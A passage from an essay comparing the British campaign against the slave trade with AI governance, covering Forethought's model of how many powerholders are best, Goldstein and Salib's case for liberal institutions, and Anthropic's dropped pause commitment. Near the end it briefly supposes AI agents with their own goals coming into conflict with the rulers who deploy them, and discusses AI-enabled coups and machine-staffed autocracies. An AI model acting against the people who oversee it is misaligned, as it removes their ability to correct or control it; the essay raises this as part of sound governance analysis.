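- 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way.
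- 1 to 100 percent of those would start from the right intuitions.

The product ranges from one person in four to one in a million. If rivals are about as rare, the benefit of adding powerholders levels off once there are 100,000 to a million of them.

Forethought also considers shared goods that everyone values a little. Suppose each of *N* people values a pound spent on such a good at only a fraction *m* of a pound spent on private aims. If everyone contributes a pound, each person gives up 1 and gains *mN*, so the deal is worthwhile only if *N* is at least 1/*m*. Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one and one-millionth, so the number of people needed is again at most about a million. Forethought also considers the quality of debate. Ten to a hundred powerholders would be enough to keep a ruler from being surrounded by flatterers, but it might take 10,000 to include someone who would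 develop rare moral ideas.

The last consideration favours smaller numbers. A "destroyer" might be able to ruin everything alone, for instance by starting a wasteful race to seize space. Let *p*, *q* and *d* be the chances that any one powerholder is a bodhisattva, a rival or a destroyer. The assumptions then imply an expected value of

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)^*N*].

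The bracketed term is the chance that there is no destroyer but at least one bodhisattva or rival. The best *N* depends heavily on how common each type is. The table sets *d* at one in a million, the middle of Forethought's range on a logarithmic scale.

| Bodhisattvas, and equally many rivals | Best number of powerholders |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 27,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 550,000 |

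At the optimistic end of Forethought's range, with one bodhisattva and one rival in every four people, three powerholders would achieve almost 90 percent of the maximum possible in the model. The estimate therefore depends on the guess that people with the right values are rare. Forethought acknowledges that its figures are very sensitive to such guesses, and suspects that the true optimum is higher because the model ignores fairness and the bad character of people who seize power. It concludes more firmly that a coup by a small group would be worse than a more diffuse concentration of power, such as growing inequality of wealth.

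Two features of the model limit how far it applies to one dissenting power. Its powerholders are people rather than states, so all 100,000 could be citizens of one country. The result therefore supports diversity within a dominant power at least as much as it supports having several powers. More seriously, a bodhisattva in the model only has to use some resources well, and never has to stop anyone else from doing wrong. The easygoers' region adds nothing in the model, good or bad, but if they kept slaves there, the bodhisattva's distant utopias would not free those slaves. The earlier calculation of the best number of powers gave worse results for ten than for three because the dissenter had to change what others did.

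### The case for existing liberal institutions

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), think writers such as MacAskill worry too much about the values of whoever holds power and too little about institutions. They want markets and democracy to govern even a future with advanced AI and settlements in space. They point out that Marx was right that early industry pushed down wages and concentrated wealth, but failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond.

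Goldstein and Salib's most relevant argument is that democracies correct errors. Voters can remove a government when they see that things are going badly, even if they do not know which policy is best. Losers accept defeat because they may win next time, so every policy is provisional. Goldstein and Salib also observe that the best-known technical analysis of lock-in assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No institution in history has had such dominance, and elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it.

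Goldstein and Salib also criticise two of MacAskill's proposals. The first, a long reflection, might require governments to block growth, since an economy growing at 3 percent a year would be about 360 times larger after two centuries. The second, "viatopia", is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Suppose a coup by a well-meaning group had a 20 percent chance of producing a viatopia worth 50 percent of the best outcome, while liberal institutions were certain to produce a society worth 45 percent. The coup would have an expected value of only 10 percent, but it would offer the only chance of viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option MacAskill's theory would recommend.

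This is a good argument against trusting one enlightened group with the future, but the slave trade exposes a weakness in the defence of liberalism. Britain had elections, a fairly free press and secure property while it was the world's largest slave trader. Voters can tell when things are going badly for themselves, but the captives had no vote, and British consumers got cheaper sugar. Goldstein and Salib say their case for liberalism depends little on moral progress, because markets serve even selfish people well. That is true only for people who can buy and sell in the market, and slaves were themselves bought and sold. Goldstein and Salib propose legal rights for AI agents with their own goals, which would meet this objection if legislators granted the rights in time. They would also limit AI votes, because otherwise anyone with enough computing power could create enough AI voters to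 form a majority.

### The companies that lead the field

A few companies develop the most capable AI systems. Among them are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of them American or American-owned.

These companies keep their leading models closed, so customers can use them only on the companies' terms. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A company, unlike Britain in 1807, has a government above it that can forbid it to act. In some ways a dissenting company is closer to the Virginia assembly, and only a state could do everything Britain did.

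### Dissent inside an AI power

The British campaign relied on churches that raised their own money and on parties that competed for office. Staff of an AI company have neither, though some are partly protected. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees see the full risk reports on its models. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the risks are acceptable, and the board approves changes to the policy. Employees who disagree cannot outvote them, but they can resign. At Freetown, the freedom to leave limited British policy more than complaints did.

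Dissenters in a democratic state can still organise, and a party that needs legitimacy might adopt their cause, as in the saintly logroll. British parties made such bargains partly because they feared unrest. Some writers on AI argue that a government living on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib answer that leaders would still need to win elections, and that the state would still depend on the citizens who owned the AI. Their answer is convincing while elections remain free, but it doesn't apply to an autocrat whose police and soldiers are machines. A world with only one AI power would depend entirely on that power's internal politics to correct a moral wrong. Its rulers might not have to fear unrest as British parties did, which is a reason to prefer several AI powers.

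### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic provides the best test so far of whether a single AI developer would dissent even when doing so put it at a disadvantage. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a policy that linked dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The policy required Anthropic to add stricter protections or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026.

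Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on all developers, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

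Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that it was high. Governments had moved slowly. The research organisation RAND said the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

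Others had followed Anthropic's example, but only in the parts that demanded less of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union came to require some kind of safety framework. No comparable agreement to stop followed, and British abolitionists had been disappointed in much the same way.

Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Williams and Freund point out that earlier versions of the policy already let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, and they had doubted that it would ever pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think it removes a signal that might have moved governments, because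 a real pause would attract far more attention than a published report. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. On balance they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not have kept, and they value its new public reports on risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the commitment later, but he thinks Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka nevertheless calls the old policy unworkable. Mowshowitz also warns that when a company known for caution endorses the logic of a race, others become less willing to make sacrifices.

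Opponents of abolition argued that other carriers would take over the trade if Britain withdrew, much as Anthropic argues that others would develop advanced AI if it did not. They were largely right in the short run, and Britain withdrew anyway. But Britain could withdraw without losing its power because its navy and most of its wealth did not depend on carrying slaves. An AI company's income, research and influence come from the models it would have to stop developing. A company that stopped for long would probably lose the power it needed to make others stop, so the British precedent gives little support to the hope that one company could be enough. A state that stopped would keep its army, courts and tax revenue, so it could withstand much greater losses.

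Slave traders did not risk being enslaved, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the developers along with everyone else. That shared risk should make it easier for many states and companies to reach an agreement, provided they believe in the danger. By 1791 Parliament had two years of sworn evidence about the slave ships, but the evidence on the most serious risks from AI is still disputed, and nobody knows whether it will become clear early enough to act on.

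In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. The promises to delay therefore do not cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation most like Britain's in 1807. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen, so its retreat is better evidence of what a company will promise than of what it would do.

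### Whether activity would change flags

A customer can switch from one company's model to another's more easily than slavers changed flags. Open-weight models make enforcement harder, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Even if all the closed developers withheld a capability, it might become freely available once open developers caught up. We don't know how long that would take, since open developers might slow down without leading models to learn from, or speed up to win customers who want that capability.

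Governments can control the training of a leading model more easily than its use. Palmerston saw that slavers were exposed when they landed their captives. Developers are exposed in a similar way because they need very large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. The governments that host these centres could therefore enforce limits on training without searching anyone else's computers. But the limits would fail if one important host refused to enforce them, as with the slave ports.

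No company has the authority to inspect its competitors. Anthropic thinks it would be best for outside bodies to judge the safety of all leading developers, under national rules similar enough to prevent a race to the bottom. This resembles the general system of policing that Britain failed to obtain after 1815. Such an arrangement for AI would need the consent of at least the United States and China.

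A state with a large enough lead in AI might not need other states' consent. Britain backed down before France and the United States because both could fight back, but a state with overwhelming military superiority would not face that limit. Of the differences between the two cases, this one most supports the view that one dissenting power is enough, since that power could make others obey. No one knows whether any state will gain such a lead. A state could also use it just as easily to impose a mistaken cause, and as the spread of drug prohibition shows, governments agreeing to a ban does not make it right.

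### Reversing a wrong later

The wrongs of the slave system could be corrected because those who profited from it could not control everyone. Virginians could break away from the king, and slaves whose labour the planters needed could rebel. Rulers with reliable AI workers and soldiers would need far fewer people, and those people would find it harder to resist. If there were only one such ruler, there might be no opponent able to end a wrong that ruler adopted, which is the strongest reason for wanting several powers.

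Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents may have their own goals and come into conflict with the rulers who use them. That possibility offers little protection if developers succeed in making AI obedient, and it brings other dangers if they fail. It protects digital minds least of all, because a developer might create workers who, unlike the rebels of 1791, would never want to be free.

Unbreakable agreements could likewise protect either a reform or a wrong. They could have held Spain to its 1817 promise to end the slave trade, but they could also have held the American states to a constitution that protected the trade permanently instead of until 1808.
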